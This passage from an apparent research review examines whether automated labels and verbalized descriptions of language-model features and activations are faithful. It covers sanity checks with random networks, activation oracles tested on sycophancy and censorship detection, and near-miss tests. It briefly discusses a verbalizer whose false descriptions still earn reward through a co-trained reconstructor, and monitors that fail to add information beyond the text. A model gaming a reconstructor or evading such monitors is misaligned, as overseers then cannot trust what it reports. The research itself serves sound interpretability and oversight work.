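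Anthropic's paraphrase and translation checks address hidden phrasing. The false-start experiment is closer to the reporter that chooses among possible worlds, because its false claims about the text may still help the reconstructor. It is a milder case, though, because the Center was worried about claims that nobody could check, whereas many of these claims contradict the text and a person with the text could reject them at once.

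Other entrants suggested compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version would have to contain enough to answer many questions, but not enough for another model to work out what the camera shows. Without the camera picture, the reporter would be less able to predict what a person would believe. A natural language autoencoder has no such restriction. An activation depends heavily on the text that produced it, so a verbalizer can earn its reward by describing that text, which is equivalent to the camera picture here.

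Even the restricted version has a counterexample. The compressor could use a human simulator to work out what a person would think likely, then store only the answers that person would give. This saves a lot of space because it discards everything that means nothing to people, but it also copies their mistakes. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure such a compressor could run in practice, since the simplest version would have to list every possible world. It expects the best practical compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

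Christiano and colleagues also considered using compression to choose between reporters. Suppose the predictor represents the world as quarks. A designer could state a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and search for a translation that fits those facts, instead of spelling out which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. This might take less information to specify than a full model of human beliefs. But the search must somehow exclude the human simulator, which would also fit what people already believe about diamonds.

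Compression therefore helps only if something also keeps the meanings of the words fixed. The earlier definition of a compressed label did this by measuring how well a reader could predict the feature from the label. In a natural language autoencoder, the reader is the reconstructor, which is trained alongside the verbalizer and can adapt to its false descriptions. Zhang and Turner's false descriptions were good compressions only for that reconstructor.

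### What carries over to feature labels

Most explainers of single features can't develop a code of this kind, because their scorers are ordinary language models that weren't trained alongside the explainer. If an explainer consistently wrote "Portuguese fishing" for features about Latin American crafts, the scorer would look for texts about fishing and the label would score badly.

A few accurate words can still give a bad label a good score, as "buff" and "Buffy" probably did for the second label of the "buff" feature. The last token seems to do the same for Zhang and Turner's descriptions. In both cases, the good score is little evidence for the vaguer claims around the quoted text.

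Verbalizers that learn from existing labels may be more likely to keep their starting guesses. For example, the one Meng and colleagues trained has no later training stage that could correct a false label. They also tell the verbalizer in its prompt that it is an expert in interpreting concepts, and its answer always begins "The target concept is:". This could lead it to name a concept even when a feature follows a spelling pattern, although the reference labels probably influence it more than the prompt does.

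The percentages from Zhang and Turner's experiment don't apply to feature labels. A whole activation reflects many things about a text at once, and a description of it can make several claims, while a feature label usually makes one or two. Zhang and Turner also judged claims against the text, but a feature label has to be right about when the feature fires. "This passage is about algebra" may be true of every text in an evidence set and still be a poor label for a feature that fires on plural nouns.

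Someone could run the same experiment on feature labels with the two-stage explainer that He and colleagues built. One copy would learn Neuronpedia's labels in the first stage, another would learn false but related labels, and both would then go through the second stage. The model that writes the test texts follows each label literally, so a false label should receive much less reward, unless the texts written to fit it happen to activate the feature anyway.

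## Taking away access to the feature

The starting-guess experiments changed the describer's starting guess but still gave it the activations. A simpler test removes the activations. If a model scores as well without them as with them, its score is no evidence that the description came from the feature. Researchers can also keep the same describer and replace the network with a random one. If the labels still score as well, the score is no evidence that the original network had learned anything worth labelling.

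Neither result would show that a particular description is false. Someone who knew only that a network processes English text might guess that it has a feature for plural nouns, and be right. A random network may also contain features that respond reliably to something, and their labels may be accurate.

### Image explanations that survived random weights

The test comes from research on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that matter most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps. Maps based on the plain gradient, which records how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, changed as they should. Maps from Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative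 values on the way back through the network, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. They also trained a classifier on digits with shuffled labels, and Guided BackProp still highlighted most of each digit.

An edge detector outlines shapes without using any network, and its pictures look much like Guided BackProp's. People expect a map to pick out the object, so an outline looks right to them whichever network was used to make it.

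Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a trained network and a random one can have the same correct map. The digit pictures contain nothing but the digit, so a map that highlights it may be right for both networks. They therefore designed tasks where the correct maps should differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a classifier to spot the incomplete ones. In another, each picture paired two things, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the answer. Guided BackProp's map for the trained network covered only the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both.

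So Guided BackProp does depend on the network, at least on these tasks. As Adebayo and colleagues argue, a method whose output never depended on the network would still be useless for explaining it. But to show that a method's output doesn't depend on the network, a researcher needs a case where the two networks should get different descriptions.

### Answering from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applies the no-access test to two verbalization methods. It defines privileged information as information that can come only from a model's internal state and not from prompting the model. The first method, Patchscopes, needs no training and inserts one activation vector into a verbalizer that is completing a sentence such as "The name of the city is". The second, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains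 a verbalizer to answer questions about the activations on every token of a text.

The questions came from a dataset that earlier studies had used to evaluate both methods. Each question is about a simple fact concerning something in the text, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The verbalizer was a copy of the target model. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the same model received the text and the question but no activations. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

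| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes came last despite an advantage in the scoring. It produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer, and Li and colleagues counted it as correct if any of those answers contained the right word. LIT beat the text-only model on athletes' sports with Llama (0.84 against 0.76) but did worse than it with Ministral (0.78 against 0.83).

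Another experiment shows how a verbalizer could do this well without privileged information. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the result to an ordinary copy of Llama. The copy's answers averaged 0.64, the same as LIT's. The activations therefore hold enough of the text for a verbalizer to recover "United States" and supply "dollar" from its own memory.

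The text-only model still computes much the same activations as the target, because it is the same network and reads the same text. Its score shows that LIT added nothing to simply asking the model, but not that LIT ignored the activations. LIT never saw the text, so it had to learn from the activations which country was meant. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer on Llama's activations, its accuracy on the six kinds of fact was between 0.00 and 0.20, which suggests that a verbalizer does badly when it can't interpret the activations it is given. The experiment can't settle which model supplied "dollar", because both are copies of the same network.

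### When the two models know different facts

Li and colleagues therefore gave the two models different knowledge. They invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game, and trained the target on their biographies and interviews with them. In one version, the facts fit what people might guess from the names. In a second, they shuffled the facts among the people. In a third, they made up both the names and the facts, so that no other model could know or guess them. In two later experiments, they also taught the verbalizer the made-up facts. The table gives averages over the six kinds of fact, calculated from their results for Llama.

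| Facts | Target knows them | Verbalizer knows them | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | Yes | No | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | Yes | No | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made up | Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Made up | Yes | Yes | | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Made up | No | Yes | | 0.37 | 0.27 |

For home countries, shuffling lowered LIT's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.03. The target had learned only the shuffled facts about these people, but the verbalizer's answers agreed better with the original ones. The verbalizer gets a name from the activations and gives the country that anyone would expect to go with it, as a human simulator would.

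When the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts, it did about as well whether or not the target had learned them too. If the target hadn't, the verbalizer's correct answers came from its own training or from guessing, and Li and colleagues point out that a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The later experiments had at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact, so a verbalizer that had learned only the list of answers would get at least a tenth right by guessing.

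The failures on shuffled and made-up facts have another possible cause. A model can store a fact in its weights without representing it in the activations that a researcher collects, and a verbalizer can't read the fact from those activations. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the made-up facts directly from the target's activations. It averaged 0.25, about the same as LIT. Either those activations contained little about the facts, or 160 people were too few to train the probe. Missing information would explain the low scores, but the verbalizer would still be wrong to give the expected country confidently without evidence from the activations.

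### Activation oracles and text inversion

A newer kind of verbalizer seems to do better. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that verbalizers trained on a wide mixture of questions can recover facts and tendencies that a target model acquired in further training, even when the input text doesn't mention them. Anthropic describes a test in which the target again hints at a secret word. The oracle reads the activation on the marker that opens the target's reply, so the hints in that reply can't reveal the word. Like the verbalizers in the earlier secret-word tests, the oracle learned only from the original model.

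That is good evidence of privileged information, but the targets were unusual. Training a model to keep one secret may leave a strong, constant trace in its activations, which would be easier to find than information the model represents only briefly. Anthropic also warns that an oracle may make inferences that the target hasn't made. If a target's activations represent several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, an oracle might combine the clues and wrongly report that the target represents the user as Irish.

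In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published oracles on models without such special training. An oracle can reconstruct the words near an activation and answer from those words. The paper calls this problem text inversion, and Li and colleagues had already found it with rebuilt inputs. The risk is greater for oracles than for most methods because the task in about 600,000 of their million training examples is to give the words before or after a given position.

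Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks where the nearby words don't give the answer away:

- **Predicting a number.** The target, Qwen3 32B, was about to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any reasoning. The oracle gave "10" and "12" again and again, for problems with answers as different as 138 and −8,369.
- **Detecting sycophancy.** A hint about the user's preference had changed the target's choice between two answers, and its reasoning defended the new choice without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell such responses from ordinary ones. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sycophantic response above a random ordinary one, was between 0.55 and 0.60. Guessing would give 0.50.
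- **Noticing missing information.** The target worked on puzzles that lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The oracle never identified what was missing in 54 attempts.

In the puzzle task, Jakkli and colleagues took neutral passages such as "That means we only need to" from responses to complete puzzles and inserted them into responses to incomplete ones, so that the oracle was given the same words while the target's situation differed. The oracle's verdict was the same in 53 of the 54 pairs, and it reported missing information for 59 per cent of the complete puzzles. As with the invented people, though, the activations on such bland words might have contained little about the puzzle, and Jakkli and colleagues don't report a probe that would settle this.

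The sycophancy result is less secure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a similar sycophancy task, the original oracle was right only half the time, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" yielded an AUC of 0.83. The paper concludes that the earlier result was largely due to this bias. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC, which a general preference for "No" wouldn't lower unless they calculated it from the final answers alone. A better explanation may be that they used only ten prompts with a hint and ten without. With one response to each, the standard error would be about 0.13, too large to distinguish 0.60 from either 0.50 or 0.83 with much confidence.

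Jakkli and colleagues also changed the target's earlier reasoning but kept the words at the tested position the same. In one case the target originally used algebra to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and in the edited version it checked only the last digit. Both versions continued with "Wait", and the researchers asked the oracle what the target was uncertain about. The oracle adjusted its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the tested words. The oracle wasn't shown those keywords, so it had recovered something from the activations, but a person could have learned as much by reading the target's reasoning.

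Jakkli and colleagues ran the oracle without activations on questions about topics that Chinese models censor. It detected censorship in seven of nine trials, compared with five when it had activations. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen and already contained the censored facts. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the work, recommends making this control standard.

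In another experiment, the oracle did detect something that the text didn't show, which text inversion can't explain. Jakkli and colleagues pushed the target's activations slightly in a direction associated with pirates, too weakly for another language model to detect any change in what the target wrote. The oracle reported that the target was thinking about "the mysteries of the sea".

Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on questions that are hard to answer from the preceding text but that the activations might plausibly answer. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They report a significant improvement on one test that gives the oracle identical words from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ.

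Their most interesting control appears only in a footnote. Comparing an oracle with an untrained model that reads the text is unfair, because only the oracle has practised answering such questions. They therefore trained a text-only model on the same questions, and it did about as well as the oracle. They ran this control only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, someone who already had the text would gain nothing by using an oracle to monitor a model. But an oracle could still show that a particular activation contains a particular piece of information, which a text-only model can't do.

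### Labels for the features of a random network

In a different version of the test, used for labels of SAE features, the explainer keeps its access to the feature but the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of them. Some random versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. These replaced either all the weights or all except the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the network's input and output.

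Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained network fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token appeared. Labels for this control scored close to chance.

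The control helps to explain why the random networks did so well. A random embedding is still the same each time its token appears, so the word "papers" leaves a recognisable pattern in a random network's activations, and an SAE can learn to detect it. In the control, the embedding for "papers" changes each time the word appears, so there is no such pattern to detect. The score therefore measures whether a label predicts when a feature fires, not whether the feature reflects anything the network learned.

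Heap and colleagues measured part of that difference separately. If p is the share of a feature's activation that falls on a particular token, the entropy of the feature is

H = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero for a feature that fires on one token only, and it grows as the activation spreads over more of them. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it stayed low. Only the trained networks had features that fired on many different tokens and still had labels that scored well.

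Their appendix also shows what the explainer wrote about random networks. In these examples, a single word accounts for the strongest activations.

| Word | Label, shortened |
|---|---|
| "papers" | The word "papers", in contexts such as academic or court documents |
| "small" | Adjectives of size, or the things they describe |
| "trainers" | People who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations |
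| "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark | People or entities with authority over something |

The first label is accurate, although the feature is of little interest. The second is too broad and would be more accurate if shorter. The last looks like an expected label. A network with random weights and random embeddings has hardly any way to represent authority, so the idea probably came from the explainer. Heap and colleagues print only the three strongest examples for each feature, and weaker examples may explain parts of the longer labels, such as the units of measurement.

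Random networks could be more useful for studying expected labels than for judging SAEs. A label that names an abstract idea, such as authority, is almost certainly wrong in a random network, whereas nobody can be sure it is wrong in a trained one. Counting such labels in random networks would therefore give a rough measure of how often an explainer adds a meaning that the feature doesn't have.

### Random dictionaries

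In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. An SAE's weights W determine when each feature fires, and its directions v are what the features add to the copy of the activations. Korznikov and colleagues fixed either W or v at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction).

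The table shows results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where chance is 0.50. Editing measures whether swapping feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
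| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random firing weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. This is somewhat generous to the baselines, because they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline matches it on all of them. In their tests across several layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

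They also had GPT-4o mini label 200 features from each SAE and use the labels to sort 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with directions kept near random ones. But the second SAE was less restricted than it seems. A label describes when a feature fires, which depends on W, and training could change W freely. The SAE could also learn a good deal through its directions, even within their limit. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that point, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

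Labels scored lower in the fairer test, which gave features random firing weights. Only about 30 per cent of these features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. That is still a lot for features whose firing directions are random, but it agrees with what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. The language model was fully trained, so a label can accurately describe what the texts along a random direction have in common, even though the model doesn't use that direction.

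### Why an expected label can pass

Taking away access to the feature can show that a score is weaker evidence than it appeared. Li and colleagues' first experiment showed this for questions about currencies and sports, and Heap and colleagues showed it for average label scores used as evidence of learning. The same comparison is useful whenever someone counts how often labels agree with a reference. For example, an explainer that wrote "plural nouns" for every feature McCann studied, without looking at any of them, would agree with the experts' labels 14 per cent of the time.

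The test is much weaker at separating compressed labels from expected ones, because an expected label also depends on the feature. The explainer in the invented example wrote "mathematical reasoning" after seeing texts full of equations. If those texts were hidden, or replaced with another feature's, it would write something else and its score would probably fall. The expected label would therefore pass the test.

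A more precise control would keep the texts the same and change only the activations, as Jakkli and colleagues did when they gave an oracle the same words from two different situations. To test labels this way, a researcher could look for two features that fire on the same algebra exercises, one on the plural nouns and the other on the equals signs. An explainer that relied on the activations would label the two features differently, while one that relied on its expectations about the texts might label both "mathematical reasoning".

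## Testing labels on new text and by intervention

To detect an expected label, a researcher needs texts for which the label wrongly predicts whether the feature fires, and a random sample contains few of them. In the invented example, the label "mathematical reasoning" is wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of the 10,000 texts. The feature fails to fire on 120 texts that contain mathematical reasoning and fires on 70 that don't.

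There are quicker ways to find disagreements:

- Write new texts that fit the label. If they resembled the 150 texts that "mathematical reasoning" covers, four in five would leave the feature silent.
- Write near misses by changing one detail of a firing text. If the feature fires on "the roots of both equations" but not on "the root of the equation", the topic alone isn't enough.
- Search a large collection for texts that fire the feature, and check whether each one fits the label. Seven in ten would not.

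Researchers can also build counterintuitive features on purpose, so that they know in advance where a sensible guess will fail.

New texts written from a label can show that it is merely too broad, as with "plural nouns", which a search can't do. However, a language model usually writes these texts, and it may share the explainer's associations. If asked for mathematical reasoning, it might produce proofs full of "roots" and "equations" that activate the feature by accident. A near miss avoids this problem because its two versions differ in only one respect.

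*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the evidence for feature labels. Evidence is weak if it consists only of selected texts that activate the feature, and moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen texts. The strongest evidence comes from counterexamples, from texts that don't activate the feature but are hard to tell from ones that do, and from showing that the label doesn't fit similar features equally well.

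### A strict reading of the best GPT-2 XL labels

Much of this testing goes back to the audit that Huang and colleagues made in 2023. They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on all the strings the label refers to, and on no others:

a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧, for every q in Q

Here a(q) is the neuron's activation on the string q, ⟦E⟧ is the set of strings the label E refers to, and Q is the set of test strings. The label "years between 2000 and 2003" is wrong if the neuron does not activate on "2001" or if it activates on "pizza".

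The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence containing each one. A check by hand found more than 95 per cent of these sentences valid. To find cases where a neuron fired on text that didn't fit its label, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that fired the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether each one fitted the label.

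The tested labels were the 0.6 per cent of the whole set to which GPT-4 gave the highest confidence. On average, the neuron fired on only 64 per cent of the strings that fitted its label, and the label fitted only 50 per cent of the strings on which the neuron fired. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when they paired labels with random neurons.

A label can be half wrong and still earn a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". Only five of the texts used to compute the score were random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of those five does is about 0.5 per cent, so the error will almost never affect the score. Across the 300 labels, the correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1, but the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation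 less likely.

The audit counted any activation above zero as firing, so a label that described only the strong activations scored lower for missing the weak ones. Many labels are also too vague to specify all and only the text that should cause firing. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's labels contain the words "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of the test.

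A shortage of words can't explain an error if another label of the same length would have fitted much better. One neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers rewrote sentences to describe large changes, for instance by changing the pandemic's impact on the economy from negligible to drastic, and the neuron responded about as strongly as it had to the small ones. "Words for the size of a change" covers both and uses no more words. Either the evidence set showed mainly small changes, or GPT-4 didn't expect a neuron to respond to opposites in the same way. Of 100 labels that the researchers inspected, at least six had missed an antonym.

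The neuron labelled "days of the week" follows a pattern at least partly based on the word "on". It also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they come after "on", and the weekdays it misses have no "on" before them. The pattern isn't complete, because the neuron fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening". The label "weekdays and websites after 'on'" would probably be more accurate with only a couple of extra words, which is what one would expect if the original were a compressed label. But an observer who noticed only the weekdays would also have missed the preposition, so the original could be an expected label too.

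Most of the strings that the labels failed to cover were unrelated to the label, but they often formed coherent groups. This is consistent with neurons having several meanings and the label describing only one of them.

### Explainers that run experiments

Huang and colleagues graded finished labels for neurons. Later researchers studied SAE features instead and began using the errors they found to correct the labels. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* searches for sentences that resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. It also replaces the single-phrase label with a structured one made of components, because a single phrase tends to leave out the feature's other meanings.

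Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, test features that supposedly track reasoning. They insert tokens into a text to see whether the tokens alone make a feature fire, and they use a language model to search for counterexamples. Their mathematical analysis gives a reason to doubt such features, because the penalty on activity in an SAE can favour simple, stable cues that accompany reasoning over the reasoning itself, which varies from text to text. For example, a feature that fired on the word "therefore" would be more active in reasoning than elsewhere, so a researcher who compared the two kinds of text could easily label it "reasoning".

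Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, let the explainer design its own tests:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten texts with the highest activations and proposes four hypotheses, at least one of them about what should leave the feature silent.
2. It writes a test text for each hypothesis, and the target model's activations show whether the feature fires.
3. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or rewords the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries another text.
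4. After several rounds, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a label.

GPT-5's ordinary Neuronpedia label for one feature of Qwen3 4B was English negative contractions with "n't". Experiments showed that only "can't" fired the feature, while "won't" and "don't" did not. The correct label, "can't", is shorter, so a need for brevity doesn't explain the error. The evidence wasn't especially weak either. If the feature doesn't fire on the other contractions, nearly all the top texts must have contained "can't", which would be unlikely for a feature that fired on every contraction. GPT-5's first label didn't reflect this pattern, but GPT-5 narrowed it after an experiment showed that "won't" had no effect, so its expectation was weak enough for a direct counterexample to correct.

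Another label, for a feature of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, described land-based contexts such as habitats, animals and planets. According to Han and colleagues, the feature detects the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. As in the "buff" case, the label seems to give a concept where the feature detects a spelling. In a third example, the agents found that a feature for locks in computer code does not respond to a lock on a door. The original label mentioned only multithreaded programming, so few readers would have expected the feature to respond to door locks, and the test confirmed the label more than it corrected it.

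The results in the table are averages over four layers of each model, with ten features per layer. The first two columns of figures show the share of new texts, written from the label alone, that brought the feature above half its highest recorded activation. The last two show the correlation between predicted and true activations on existing texts.

| Model | New texts, Neuronpedia | New texts, SAGE | Existing texts, Neuronpedia | Existing texts, SAGE |
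|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

GPT-5 wrote both sets of labels, so the gains come from the experiments rather than from a better explainer. The gains are much larger on new texts than on existing ones, which suggests that the original labels were mostly too broad. If a feature fires on "can't" but not on "won't", the label "negative contractions" predicts its activations well enough in texts where the contraction happens to be "can't", but new texts written from the label will often contain "won't". However, a label that was too narrow would also do well on new texts, since every text written from it might activate the feature.

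He and colleagues train their explainer on results of this kind, and their reward has the same weakness. A label's score is the highest activation that any of its four test texts reaches. One success in four therefore earns the full score, and the label isn't penalized for leaving out other texts that activate the feature. When the researchers let the explainer propose more labels for each feature, new texts activated the feature more often, but the labels described its effect on the model's output less well.

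Training can make a label more specific without making it better. One label began as "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. After a round of training, it named the opening tag for a table footnote, and the texts written from it still didn't activate the feature. After the next round, it named the superscript tags, and all the texts written from it activated the feature.

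He and colleagues also gave three people a near-miss test. For each of 50 features, a person read a label and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. Guessing would give 25 correct answers. People averaged 31 with Neuronpedia's default labels, 37.3 with GPT-5's, 40.7 with Claude's and 43.7 with the trained explainer's. The default labels therefore helped little with the texts on which a label is most likely to be wrong.

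### Dart and "Hates"

He and colleagues chose two labels as failures. One was for the Dart feature, and Neuronpedia's full label for it was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about Dart's standard library activated the feature at 135.5, while the highest activation in Neuronpedia's record was 80.6.

Compression doesn't explain the label, because it has 11 words and "the Dart programming language" has only four. The explainer, a small model called GPT-4o mini, may have had too little evidence, but that isn't very likely, since the recorded texts activated the feature strongly and so presumably contained Dart code. The remaining explanation is that it saw code in a particular language and wrote what anyone would write about code in general. That fits an expected label, though the model may just have failed to recognise Dart. The label's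 failure in testing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the label mentions programming instructions of any kind. A sentence about Dart would have fitted it too, but the model that wrote the test chose HTML.

GPT-5 had labelled the "Hates" feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". "Hates" is one of those verbs, but the feature doesn't fire on such verbs in general. Compression doesn't explain this error either, because the narrower label "'Hates' in film titles" is shorter. Generalizing from one word to its grammatical class resembles generalizing from "can't" to all negative contractions, which suggests that the error came from expectation.

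But thin evidence is a more plausible explanation here than it was for Dart. The made-up film titles activated the feature far more strongly than any text recorded on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's texts may have contained hardly any such titles, and perhaps only weak activations on assorted verbs, in which case GPT-5's label was reasonable. To test this, someone could add the film titles to the evidence and ask GPT-5 for a new label. If it still wrote "third-person singular verbs", expectation would be the better explanation.

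The replacement label needs testing too. He and colleagues' explainer described film titles that include "Hates", but its test sentence contained three such titles, so the result can't show whether the feature depends on a title, a film or a capital letter. "She hates Paris in the winter" and "The Dog Loves Mondays" would be good near misses to test.

### Right about inputs, wrong about effects

A label that predicts when a feature fires may still mislead someone who wants to change the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested for effects by moving a neuron's value from one prompt to another:

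1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "2001".

They designed tasks like this for common subjects of labels, such as numbers, verbs and places, and swapped the values of whole groups of neurons. Swapping neurons chosen by their labels worked about as often as swapping random neurons on every subject except numbers. Swapping neurons chosen because they fired on the right words and stayed silent on others worked far more often, so the activations contained information about effects that the labels left out. But they found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so an accurate label for one neuron might have no visible effect to predict.

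*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to label a feature by its effect on the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into scores for each possible next token, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from either list.

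In their example, a feature fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, but when they amplify it, the model writes about war. The feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would explain both results. "Business competition" would be a good label for the inputs, but it would mislead someone who amplified the feature to get more text about business.

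They test labels against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For inputs, a language model writes five sentences that fit the label and five that don't, and the label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. This test is lenient. If sentences written for "mathematical reasoning" activated the invented feature as often as the texts that label covers do, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the five activated it, so the label would usually pass. "Plural nouns", which is true of every text that activates the feature, would pass only 23 per cent of the time.

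To test a label against a feature's outputs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify the feature and two random ones separately, and a judge model picks the set of generated texts that matches the label. On one group of features from Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49 per cent of the time with labels based on texts that make the feature fire, and 57 and 55 per cent with the two kinds of output-based label, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Labels based on firing texts did better than output-based labels when tested on inputs, and labels that drew on both inputs and outputs generally did best. The researchers describe the output test as fairly noisy.

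They also compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41 per cent of cases. In 23 per cent, the output label was a more general version of the input label. In another 23 per cent, the labels described different aspects of the feature and together gave a fuller account. In the remaining 13 per cent, they had no clear relation. So for more than half of these features, a label could be right about the input or the output but incomplete or misleading about the other.

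Output labels can even help find inputs that activate a feature when its evidence set is empty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never fired on Neuronpedia's texts and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the features in one kind of SAE and 9 per cent in another.

In an SAE, the weights W that make a feature fire need not involve the same words as the direction v that the feature passes on to later layers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare W with the numbers that represent each token at the model's input, and v with the weights that score tokens at its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in early layers lined up with recognisable groups of input words, but almost none lined up with output words. By the final layer, more than half lined up with output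 words. The exact shares depend on cut-offs that the researchers set by inspection, but the trend on the output side held under large changes to those cut-offs.

Other features mainly affect attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Some change which earlier tokens the new token attends to, and others make a token more likely to be attended to later. When Liu and Deng removed such a feature, the attention it was meant to influence typically changed at least nine times as much as when they removed a comparable feature. The texts that activate the feature don't show this role, so a label written from them would omit it, however long the label was.

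Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a more general limit. Let F(x) be the model's output for the activations x, and let ζ be a direction in which the activations never vary across the recorded texts. Now define a second function,

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

where x₁ is the activation vector of any recorded text. On every recorded text the added term is zero, so F and G fit the data equally well. But an edit that moves the activations along ζ affects F and G differently, and a longer ζ makes the difference as large as one likes. Records of activations and outputs therefore can't settle what such an edit will do.

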